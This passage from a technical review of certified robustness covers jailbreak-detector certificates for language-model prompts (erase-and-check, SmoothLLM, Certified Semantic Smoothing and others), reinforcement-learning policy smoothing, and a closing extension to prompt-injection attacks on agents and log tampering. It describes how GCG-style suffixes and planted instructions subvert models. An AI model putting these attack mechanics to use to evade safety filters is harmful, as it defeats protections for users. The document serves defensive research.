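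Edit distance can also be too broad a measure, since changing a single word may reverse the meaning, as Huang and colleagues point out. They defend it as an approximation of the attacker's effort rather than a measure of meaning, arguing that when an attack program makes one small change after another, the distance grows with the number of steps. They also think a certificate has to cover some harmless or broken files, because nobody can specify exactly which altered files still work as the original did. A certificate that covers too much is still valid, though its radius may be smaller than necessary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying against changes to thousands or millions of bytes remains an open problem.

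Zhang and colleagues do not consider paraphrases because it is difficult to rewrite whole sentences without changing their meaning, and changing a few words is often enough for an attack. That argument has weakened as language models have become good at rewriting. An attacker with such a model may need no more effort to paraphrase a whole text than to swap in a single synonym, in which case the number of edits no longer reflects the effort of the attack.

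## 2023 to 2026: certificates for language-model prompts

Chat assistants refuse many harmful requests, but attackers can often alter a request so that the model complies, which is called a jailbreak. The attack program GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) automates this by searching for a suffix to append to the request. The suffix is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and often looks like gibberish. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which 20-token suffixes reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%.

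### From free text to a vote

A language model replies in free text, and two harmless replies to the same request may have hardly a sentence in common. To certify anything by voting, researchers first have to turn each reply or prompt into a label. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three ways of doing this:

- A detector reads the prompt and labels it harmful or safe before the model answers.
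- The defender checks whether the reply begins with "sure", because many jailbreaks search for a suffix that produces this word. The certificate then says nothing about attacks with another target.
- The model answers, and a judge labels the reply safe or unsafe.

Judging replies is the most general option, since a judge could also check code or mathematics, but Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates for it to remain difficult to obtain. Such a certificate would also cover only the judge's verdict, so an attacker could still change the reply as long as the verdict stayed the same. Most of the work therefore certifies detectors.

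As with malware, attackers have little to gain from a false alarm, so several methods certify only that harmful prompts stay flagged.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them, so it doesn't need a majority.

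If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The certified accuracy is therefore the share of harmful requests that the filter recognises without any attack. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained for the task.

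A majority vote needs more than half of its copies to be free of the attacker's tokens, which limits the certified radius. Erase-and-check needs only one such copy, so it has no comparable limit. But wrongly flagging a single copy is also enough to reject a safe prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of copies at random, checking 21 copies would reject 19% of safe prompts. Erase-and-check did much better in tests with up to 20 tokens erased, labelling 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened safe prompts. This accuracy is not certified, so an attacker might still get a safe prompt rejected.

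Two extensions cover attackers who insert tokens elsewhere, but they require more checks. Suppose the detector receives a prompt of 30 tokens and the attacker may have added up to 20 of them. If the additions are at the end, 21 checks are enough. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try erasing every possible block, which takes 411 checks. If they may be scattered, it has to try erasing every set of up to 20 tokens, which takes about a billion checks. Kumar and colleagues also tested a variant that checks only a random subset of the shortened versions. It detected over 90% of GCG's prompts with 30% of the checks, but it has no certificate.

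Erasing tokens can restore the original request only if the attacker has added text to it. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, no shortened version contains the original, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a harmful request that the filter misses even without added text, for example because of unusual wording.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduces a defence that changes characters at random instead of erasing tokens. It makes N copies of the prompt, each with a fixed share of its characters altered, and sends them to the language model. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the replies that agree with the majority. The method relies on the observation that GCG suffixes often stop working after small changes.

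The guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix is "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change. *SmoothLLM* calls this a "simplifying" assumption and supports it with experiments. The rest is counting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the proof as a series of N flips of a biased coin, where heads means that a copy has at least k changes in the suffix. If α is the probability of heads, the attack fails with probability

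Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1−α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Unlike the certificates for image and text classifiers, which hold for every permitted change, this guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a suffix that survives k changes. Nobody has shown that such suffixes do not exist.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks declined steadily as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with scattered changes, they fitted the curve

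success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The constant at the end means that, according to this curve, 1.3% of attacks would succeed however many characters changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if, after k or more changes, it still works with probability at most ε. This gives the lower bound

α ≥ (1−ε) · Pr(at least k changes fall in the suffix)

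In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. They accept ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve then gives k = 6. The probability that at least six changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.929. The researchers recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. By their formula, three copies give a 98.6% chance, and ten give more than 99.99%.

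These high figures depend on applying an average over many attacks to each individual suffix, which the measurements don't support. An average of 5% could mean that each suffix works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case a vote almost always stops it. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes work on every copy, and no number of votes would stop those. An attacker would look for suffixes of the second kind. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies during a vote, and they acknowledge that k and ε need new measurements for other attacks and models. PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, was harder to disrupt than GCG and would require a larger k.

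### Worst-case bounds as a packing problem

Chen and colleagues removed the assumption about the attack. They considered a detector that scores each randomly altered copy of a prompt from 0 to 1, and asked how low its average score could fall after an attacker changed d tokens.

They describe the calculation as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with items of different weights and values. Each possible altered copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of drawing it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of drawing it from the attacked prompt. The detector's average score on the original prompt, p_A, fixes the total weight in the bag. For the worst possible detector, the bag holds the items with the lowest value for their weight, and their total value is the lowest score the attack could cause. If p_A is the only thing known about the detector, no better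 bound is possible.

When the random alteration masks tokens, there are only two kinds of item. A copy that shows a changed token cannot arise from the attacked prompt, so its value is zero. A copy that hides all the changed tokens is equally likely to arise from either prompt. The attacked score is therefore at least

p_A − Δ, where Δ = 1 − (1−q)^d

This is the familiar bound for independent ablation with retention rate q, but the radii come from a different decision rule. Chen and colleagues' detector flags a prompt if its average score is at least 0.000046, or about one harmful verdict in 22,000 copies. With 90% of the tokens visible, this threshold can certify up to four changed tokens, while a majority vote can't certify even one.

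The researchers built detectors by giving language models a suitable instruction. They certified the detectors for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench at 99% confidence, using one million copies of each request. They altered about 10% of the tokens or characters.

| Random alteration | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
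| Randomly replaced tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Randomly replaced characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The first two rows give average radii in tokens. The last row gives them in characters for noise like SmoothLLM's, with no assumption about the suffix. Chen and colleagues proved that, at the same average score, replacing tokens certifies at least as much as masking them. In the experiments, neither method was consistently better, probably because a false token can mislead a detector more than a missing one.

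These radii depend heavily on the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative configurations, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts and caution that this doesn't independently measure the rate of false alarms. Using the low threshold also takes a lot of computation. If an attack reduces the share of harmful verdicts to 0.000046, a filter needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful verdict.

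A second experiment covers changes after the first ten tokens, in a region that includes the rest of the request and added padding. With 25% of this region altered, Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for replacement. These figures count substitutions within a padded region of fixed length, so they don't certify against an arbitrary six-token suffix. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

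Chen and colleagues argue that short requests leave little room for larger radii. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal would make a request harmless. K might be 2 for a request that needs both a harmful action and a target. Changing those K tokens can make the request harmless, and a correct detector should then change its label, so the correct label can stay constant only within a radius of at most K − 1. The researchers estimated K by hand, and the average limit was 2.12 tokens, close to the certified radii.

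The bound gives the same limit for masking. If the detector's score is zero whenever all K tokens are hidden, p_A is at most 1 − (1−q)^K. Subtracting Δ leaves at most (1−q)^d − (1−q)^K, which is positive only when d is smaller than K. Repeating a request five times raised the estimated limit to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius with 25% of the tokens masked rose only to 6.84. Random masking treats all tokens alike, so it can't benefit fully from the extra copies.

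### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to ablation with a majority vote. A deployed language model receives the user's text inside a fixed template of instructions and formatting marks, and hiding parts of the template can disrupt the model's output. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, always keeps the template visible and hides all but k of the N tokens in the user's text (the payload). The guarantee therefore assumes that the attacker can't alter the template.

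In a language model, attention is the mechanism through which each token's internal representation draws on earlier tokens. Certified Semantic Smoothing hides tokens by blocking all attention to them, so their content cannot influence the answer. This doesn't require a mask symbol, which chat models usually haven't been trained with. Unlike deletion, it also leaves the position numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged. Two prompts of equal length that match at every visible position therefore produce the same output, as the ablation proof requires. But an inserted token shifts the positions of the tokens after it. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who can insert and delete tokens as well as substitute them, although their proof covers only substitutions.

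Since language models normally read complete text, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give the correct safety label or refusal when random tokens in the prompt were hidden. With 70% of the payload visible, GCG's success rate was 1.2%, compared with 84.2% against the original model. The success rates of two other attack programs also fell, from 68.9% to 0.8% for TAP and from 72.1% to 1.5% for AutoDAN. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the original model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. None of the experiments separates the effect of the vote from that of the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model might resist these attacks without any ablation.

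The certificate has a more serious problem. Let Z be the number of changed tokens among the visible ones, so that P(Z=0) = 1 − Δ. Cheng and colleagues state that the label is safe if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P(Z=0)

The standard gap condition requires a lead of more than 2Δ, which equals 2 − 2P(Z=0). The paper's proof derives this condition in its last step, and the paper uses it again in an approximation for small k. But the theorem and the certification algorithm contain the weaker version.

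A small example, not from the paper, shows that the weaker version fails. A payload has four tokens, and the classifier votes four times, seeing a different token each time. Three tokens produce the label "harmful" and one produces "safe". If the attacker may change two tokens, P(Z=0) is 1/2 and the printed condition requires a lead above zero. The actual lead is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the label is certified. But the attacker can replace two of the three "harmful" tokens with ones that produce "safe", which changes the vote to 3 to 1 for "safe". The standard condition correctly gives no certificate, because it requires a lead of more than 1, which is impossible.

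With two labels, the printed condition amounts to p_A > Δ, but a valid certificate needs p_A > 1/2 + Δ. The table compares Cheng and colleagues' reported median radii with the largest radii that the two conditions permit. These limits were calculated for unanimous votes, with the researchers' sample size of 100,000 and confidence level of 99.9%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

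| Payload kept | Reported median radius | Limit under the printed condition | Limit under the standard condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

With 70% of the payload visible, the setting the researchers recommend, no valid certificate exists. At 50% and 70%, the reported medians exceed what the printed condition allows, so the mistake in the formula can't be the only error. The attacks' low success rates were measured directly, so they don't depend on the formula. They show resistance to three attack programs but don't guarantee resistance to others.

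### Filling the gaps with synonyms

CluCERT's stability factor γ already needed a justification that the original text can't provide, and the method has another problem when used on prompts. Wang and colleagues replace hidden words with synonyms, so the replacements depend on the hidden words. If the attacker changes "parcel" to "invoice" and the mask hides that position, the model may read "bill" instead of "package". The masked copies of the original and altered prompts can therefore differ even when the mask hides every change, but the ablation proof requires them to be identical in that case.

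CluCERT also groups the altered copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. This can raise the winning label's share, but it can also make the result less stable. In a hypothetical text, 55% of the copies are in one group, all labelled A, and 45% are in another, all labelled B. Label A receives every counted vote. If an attack moves 10% of the copies to the second group, that group becomes the largest and B receives every counted vote. Each label's share changes by 100 percentage points, but the certificate would allow for a change of at most 10.

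To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues first use a language model to select the most important words in the prompt, and they measure the certified radius on this shorter text. Changing one word of the original prompt might alter the selection and so change several words of the shorter text. A radius of three words in the shorter text therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to three changed words in the user's prompt.

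### Text and images together

A prompt can combine text and an image that are each harmless alone but harmful together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a detector for such prompts by randomly altering tokens in the text and adding Gaussian noise to the image. The attacker may change up to d tokens and also alter the image by an amount of size ε.

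Separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough, because both attacks can use up the same lead. The effect is easy to calculate when the text noise is ablation. Their theorem then reduces to the following lower bound on the share of "unsafe" votes after the attack, provided that p_A is greater than Δ:

(1−Δ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A−Δ)/(1−Δ)) − ε/σ)

Suppose "unsafe" has 70% of the votes, 10% of the tokens are visible, and the attacker changes one token. The text attack alone leaves "unsafe" with at least 60%, and an image attack of size 0.4σ alone leaves it with at least 55%. Neither attack alone could overturn the majority, but together they could reduce the share to 46%.

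The researchers collected 400 internet memes that LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, flagged only when given both the image and the text. They used the same very low threshold as Chen and colleagues and replaced tokens at random, because the masking bound weakens quickly as a suffix grows. Against text suffixes, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignored image attacks. The average fell to 0.33 tokens if the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text. The suffix averages come from 100 examples for which at least one method could certify something, so they overstate the protection for the whole collection. The average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also change one token, compared with 3.99 for image attacks alone. Certifying one example across several text budgets took about 500 seconds on an AI GPU.

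### How much of a prompt a detector needs

Few experiments with language models hide as much text as a valid majority certificate requires. Chen and colleagues altered 10% or 25% of the tokens in most of their tests, and Cheng and colleagues recommend hiding 30%. These safety experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well the newest models classify very sparse prompts.

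Cheng and colleagues' results at 10% retention are the most relevant but hard to interpret. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 34.2%, where guessing gives 25%. A separate detector could avoid this loss, because only the detector would need to read ablated copies of the prompt and the main model could read the full text. If the reported median radius of 28 tokens is accurate, at least half of the harmful prompts were labeled correctly on about 95% of their ablated copies. Under the standard condition, that rate would certify a radius of five tokens.

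Chen and colleagues' analysis gives reason to doubt that a detector could reach 95% by recognising the harmful content. Their hand-made estimates imply that about three tokens make a typical request harmful. With 10% of the tokens visible, all three are hidden in 73% of the copies, so a detector that relies on them could flag at most 27%. The fine-tuned model may have learned other features of the test prompts, or it may refuse most sparse text whatever its content, which would produce large certificates but also cause it to reject harmless prompts. Measuring false alarms on harmless prompts at the same retention rate would distinguish these explanations.

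Combined text and images are even harder to certify. Delattre and colleagues tested a method that keeps random parts of the text and the image. On their memes, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell below even the very low threshold at every retention rate, so the method couldn't certify any of them.

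## 2021 to 2024: adversaries who act over many steps

Each certificate for prompts covers a single decision. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures immediate success. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one complete run, such as a game. In 2021, two research groups published certificates for the total reward of an episode.

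The attacker in this work falsifies observations. For example, an attacker might alter a robotic arm's sensor readings without touching the arm. The arm's true position then changes only through the actions the policy takes in response to the false readings.

### Certifying each action

One way to protect an episode is to certify every action in it. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues proved for individual steps that no change below a fixed size could alter the chosen action. If this holds at every step, the total reward stays the same. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the guarantee for the total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute if even one action can change.

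Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtain step certificates from Gaussian noise. Their agents rely on Q-values, a network's estimates of the total future reward after each possible action. CROP averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

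r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂))

This is the formula for image classifiers, with Q-values replacing vote shares. Rescaled Q-values of 0.80 and 0.60 give a radius of 0.29σ, while 0.62 and 0.60 give 0.03σ. The radius is smallest when the top two actions have nearly equal Q-values, even though switching between them may reduce the reward only slightly.

In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, an attack smaller than the lowest radius in the episode changes neither the agent's actions nor its total reward. For larger attacks, Wu and colleagues work out which actions the attacker could cause at each step and follow every resulting course of the game. The agent is guaranteed at least the lowest total reward among these courses. The search can grow quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million courses. They limit it by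 discarding unnecessary branches and storing results for reuse.

They certified agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the guaranteed minimum reward matched the reward measured under attack for a wide range of attack sizes. On Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the search gave useful guarantees only for small attacks and little noise. The radius on Pong rose and fell periodically as the ball moved between the players.

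### Why the Gaussian proof fails over several steps

An episode certificate guarantees the total reward even if some actions change. The proof for images with Gaussian noise assumes that the attacker shifts all the noisy copies of an input by one fixed amount. It therefore doesn't cover an episode, even if all the observations are joined into one long input, because the attacker can choose later changes after seeing how the agent reacted to earlier noise.

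In a simple example, an episode has two observations, each a single number whose true value is 0. The agent adds noise with σ = 1 to both. The attacker adds 0.6 to the first observation and then watches the agent's action, which shows whether the noisy value was positive. If it was, the attacker adds 0.8 to the second observation. If not, the attacker subtracts 0.8 from it.

Without the attack, the pairs of noisy observations form a round cloud centred on (0, 0). Under attack, the right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down. No single shift turns the first cloud into the second, so the proof for images doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues use a similar two-step example to show that a guarantee against such an attacker needs a new proof.

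CROP's step certificates cover every change up to a given size in every state the agent can reach, so they hold regardless of how the attacker chooses the change.

### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise of width σ to every observation before it reaches the policy. The agent acts on that one noisy observation rather than taking a vote over many noisy copies, as a smoothed classifier does, so the defence adds almost no computation at run time.

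The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. If εᵢ is the change at step i, the attack must satisfy

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_t‖²) ≤ B

The attacker may divide the budget freely across steps, for example by saving it for when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle. In the two-step example, the attack uses a budget of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

The proof treats an episode as an exchange between two systems. System A contains the environment and the agent, and at each step it produces a record of the current state, the observation and the previous action. System B contains the attacker and the noise, and it returns an offset ηᵢ, the sum of the attacker's change εᵢ and the random noise δᵢ. The attacker may use everything that has happened so far, including earlier noise, but must choose εᵢ before the defender draws δᵢ.

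System A may also use the entire history. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, which means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The proof doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers agents with memory and environments where events have delayed effects.

Let p be the probability that an episode without an attack reaches a chosen total reward. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

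Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the same expression as for a single image, so reacting to earlier noise gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. The table shows the guaranteed probability of success, calculated from the formula, for three values of p.

| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 87.4% | 74.0% | 36.1% | 8.8% |
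| 80% | 63.4% | 43.7% | 12.3% | 1.5% |

The first row is the best result that 10,000 test episodes can support at 95% confidence, because even if all of them succeed, the lower bound on p is 99.97%.

These are probabilities over many episodes, so an agent with a guaranteed success rate of 74% may still fail in the next game, whereas a smoothed classifier with a certificate keeps its label. The defender also has to estimate p from episodes without an attacker, so certification requires a simulator or another environment that behaves like the real one.

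### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

The proof first shows that it is enough to consider deterministic attackers, who always respond to the same history in the same way. An attacker who makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected damage is the average of theirs. At least one of them must therefore do at least as much damage as the mixture.

Now take the complete record of an episode and compare its probability density with and without the attack. Given the same history, system A behaves identically in both cases, so its probabilities cancel. Only the noise contributes to the ratio:

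attacked density / clean density = exp( Σ (2ηᵢ·εᵢ − ‖εᵢ‖²) / (2σ²) )

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the worst case. Among all sets of records with probability p without the attack, the set of records with the lowest ratios has the lowest probability under attack. The attack therefore does the most damage when exactly these records count as successes.

This set can be complicated because each εᵢ depends on the history. Kumar and colleagues simplify it by working backwards from the end of the episode. They first let the attacker use any leftover budget in the last step, which cannot reduce the worst-case damage. They then fix the history up to the last two steps that the attacker changes. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the damage depends only on the combined length of these two changes. Moving the combined length into the earlier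 step does not change the worst-case probability.

In the two-step example, the changes of 0.6 and 0.8 have a combined length of 1, whether the second is positive or negative. An attacker who adds 1 to the first observation and nothing to the second has the same worst-case effect. Repeating this replacement over a longer episode moves the entire budget into the first observation, and then into a single number within it. The result is an ordinary shift of size B, so the bound for images applies.

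The result concerns the worst combination of environment and policy, so it doesn't mean that attackers should use their whole budget at the start of a real game. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination to show that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In their one-step game, the policy chooses the rewarded action if the first number in the noisy observation is below a threshold, and an unrewarded action otherwise. A shift of size B reduces the probability of success to exactly the bound.

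### From a threshold to the expected reward

In Pong with a single goal, the total reward is 0 or 1, so one threshold is enough. For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to every threshold and add up the results. This works because the average of a non-negative score equals the area under the curve of Pr(score ≥ x).

Suppose an agent can score 0, 100 or 200 points. Without an attack, it scores at least 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.80, so its average is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 = 175. With B = σ, these probabilities can fall to 0.740 and 0.437. The guaranteed average is therefore about 118.

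The probabilities come from a sample of episodes, and their confidence bounds must hold at all thresholds simultaneously. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such bounds by subtracting √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) from every observed probability, where m is the number of episodes and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is about 1.4 percentage points. In Cartpole, an agent earns one point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The researchers obtained slightly better results on this task by computing a separate Clopper–Pearson bound at each of the 200 steps and dividing the permitted error among them.

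### Results in four environments

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two video games and two control problems. They certified each agent with 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence.

| Environment | New observation at each step | Length of an episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 measurements | up to 200 steps | steps survived |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 grey pixels | about 100 steps | 1 for a win, otherwise 0 |
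| Freeway, hard mode | 84 × 84 grey pixels | 250 steps | game score |
| Mountain Car | position and velocity | up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

The attacker could alter each observation only once, when it first appeared. The agents remembered several recent observations, and an altered one stayed altered in memory. The step certificates of 2020 guarantee that the agent chooses the same item from a list of actions, so they cannot apply to Mountain Car, where the agent chooses its acceleration from a continuous range.

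The researchers compared the guaranteed average reward of smoothed agents with the measured reward of unprotected agents under an attack designed for this budget. The attack used its budget only at steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the estimated future reward. On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward against every attack was higher than the unprotected agents' measured reward against this one. The researchers don't claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

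They also attacked the smoothed agents, which did much better than their guarantees. The researchers leave open whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. They suggest that a smoothed agent may be harder to attack than a smoothed classifier because the agent acts on a single new noise sample that the attacker cannot foresee. Their attack searched for changes that mislead the policy on average over 128 samples.

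The certificates failed on the full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 goals. The smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was no higher than the unprotected agent's measured reward under attack. The bound assumes nothing about the environment, so it must cover cases where one early change ruins all later rewards, and it does not account for the near independence of Pong's rounds. Because of that independence, an attacker needs √25 = 5 times the budget to harm each of 25 rounds as much as a single round, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

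### Step certificates and episode certificates compared

CROP also includes episode certificates, which allow a change of size ε at each of an episode's H steps. This corresponds to a total budget of ε√H, which grows with the square root of the episode's length. One of these certificates gives a lower bound on a percentile of the total reward, using the same Gaussian expression as policy smoothing with B = ε√H. Wu and colleagues derived this bound for a fixed sequence of changes, but by Kumar and colleagues' theorem, it also holds against attackers who react.

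In a game of 250 steps, changes of 0.1σ at every step add up to a budget of 1.58σ. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, an episode certificate then guarantees a success rate of only 53%. If every action had a certified radius above 0.1σ, a step certificate would guarantee that the attack changed none of the agent's actions, however long the game lasted. But the radius would have to be that large even at steps where the agent has no clear preference.

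A step certificate is stronger when the agent always chooses decisively and the attacker can make only small changes at each step. An episode certificate is more useful when some actions can change without much harm, or when the attacker can concentrate a limited budget on a few steps.

### Other distances and later work

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses f-divergences, which measure the difference between two probability distributions, to limit how far an attack can alter the distribution of episodes. It then uses convex optimisation to find the lowest expected reward within that limit, which gives a lower bound on the expected reward under attack. For reactive attackers, it relies on the earlier result that the whole budget can go into the first step.

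For changes measured by L2 distance, their guaranteed rewards were higher than those of policy smoothing, especially on Freeway with larger budgets. The advantage shrank as noise increased. On Cartpole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039.

With exact probabilities, however, no valid method that uses only the distribution of rewards could improve on policy smoothing. This is because the reward in a one-step game could fall steadily as the first number in the noisy observation rises. An attack that raises this number by B would then lower the probability of reaching every threshold to exactly the policy-smoothing bound, so the average reward would also fall to its bound. If both calculations are correct, the advantage of ReCePS must come from how it handles finite samples or a limited number of thresholds.

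ReCePS also covers the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. A policy-smoothing certificate for an L2 budget B already covers every change with an L1 size of at most B, because the L2 size of a change is never larger than its L1 size.

ReCePS uses the L0 distance only for actions. In this setting, the attacker may change a limited number of the agent's actions but not its observations. As a defence, the agent takes the worst available action with a fixed probability at each step. This makes episodes with and without an attack more alike, which makes a certificate possible but lowers the agent's reward. In tests on Cartpole, a higher probability of taking the worst action made the agent more robust.

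Two later works keep Gaussian noise. In one, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), Wang, Moore and colleagues train agents to have larger certificates by widening the gap between the two highest Q-values. Widening it directly made the network overestimate future rewards, so they trained a second network normally and made the main one imitate its choices. They report guaranteed average rewards up to twice those of earlier training methods.

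Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to users who prefer a reliable reward to a higher but more variable one. Instead of the average total reward X, they certify

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)], with β < 0

For β close to zero, this is approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises variation. Training agents to avoid risk generally improved the certificates, particularly against larger attacks. Beyond a certain point, the agents became too cautious and the guaranteed reward fell again. The method covers Lp distances with p ≥ 1, which excludes L0.

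None of these five methods uses ablation or certifies a policy against an attacker who can replace a limited number of observed elements with anything. An L2 certificate can cover a few such replacements if the values are bounded. With pixel values between 0 and 1, replacing r pixels changes an image by an L2 distance of at most √r, so a budget of B covers B² pixels, but words have no comparable scale. The adaptive lemma also depends on Gaussian noise being the same in every direction, so a certificate based on hiding words or tool results needs a different proof.

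## Ablation along an agent's trajectory

A proof based on hiding words would suit agents that read e-mails and web pages. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, prompt injection works because language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and agents routinely read untrusted text. The review cites an early benchmark in which planted instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. It concludes that existing defences reduce the risk without removing it.

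The proofs below extend randomized ablation to agents. Apart from the steps credited to named works, they are original derivations that nobody has peer-reviewed.

### Classifying a finished log

Suppose an agent has finished adding up the unpaid invoices in a mailbox. A separate classifier then takes the log of 40 entries and classifies the run as hijacked or not. The log is now a fixed input, so the static certificate holds against an attacker who edits a limited number of its entries.

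The certificate doesn't cover a change made during the run. If the attacker planted an instruction in the e-mail at entry 6 and the agent obeyed it, entries 6 to 40 may all differ from those of a run without the attack. The L0 distance between the two logs would then be 35, although the attacker altered only one entry. With 5% of the entries visible, no certificate can cover more than 13 changed entries.

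A run in which the agent leaks the correspondence should get a different label from one in which it doesn't, so a larger radius wouldn't help. A more useful certificate would guarantee that the verdict "hijacked" stays the same if the intruder later tampers with the log. Intruders often want to erase their traces, and random deletion gives much larger radii when the tampering is limited to erasure.

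Let p be the share of "hijacked" votes on the full log when the defender keeps each entry with probability q. Let p′ be the share after the intruder has erased r entries. By the first inequality in the RS-Del proof,

p ≤ (1−q)^r · p′ + 1 − (1−q)^r, which gives p′ ≥ 1 − (1−p)/(1−q)^r

Huang and colleagues derive this bound as a special case of their edit-distance certificate. With 5% of the entries visible and 1,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, the verdict stays the same if the intruder erases any 83 entries from a long log. If the intruder can also insert or replace entries, the radius is 13. Erasure is easier to withstand because it adds nothing that could produce votes for the other label.

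### Masking a live run once

To protect an agent while it is running, the defender can filter the text that reaches it:

1. A token arrives from outside, for example in an e-mail, a web page or a tool result.
2. The program tosses a coin that the attacker can't foresee. It keeps the token with probability q and otherwise deletes it.
3. The decision is final. A kept token stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads at each step, and a deleted token never returns.

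The user's instruction and the agent's own actions stay visible, on the assumption that the attacker can't edit them directly. The attacker may change up to ρ incoming tokens in total and may watch everything the agent does, including the results of earlier coin tosses. But the attacker must choose each token before the program tosses the coin for it.

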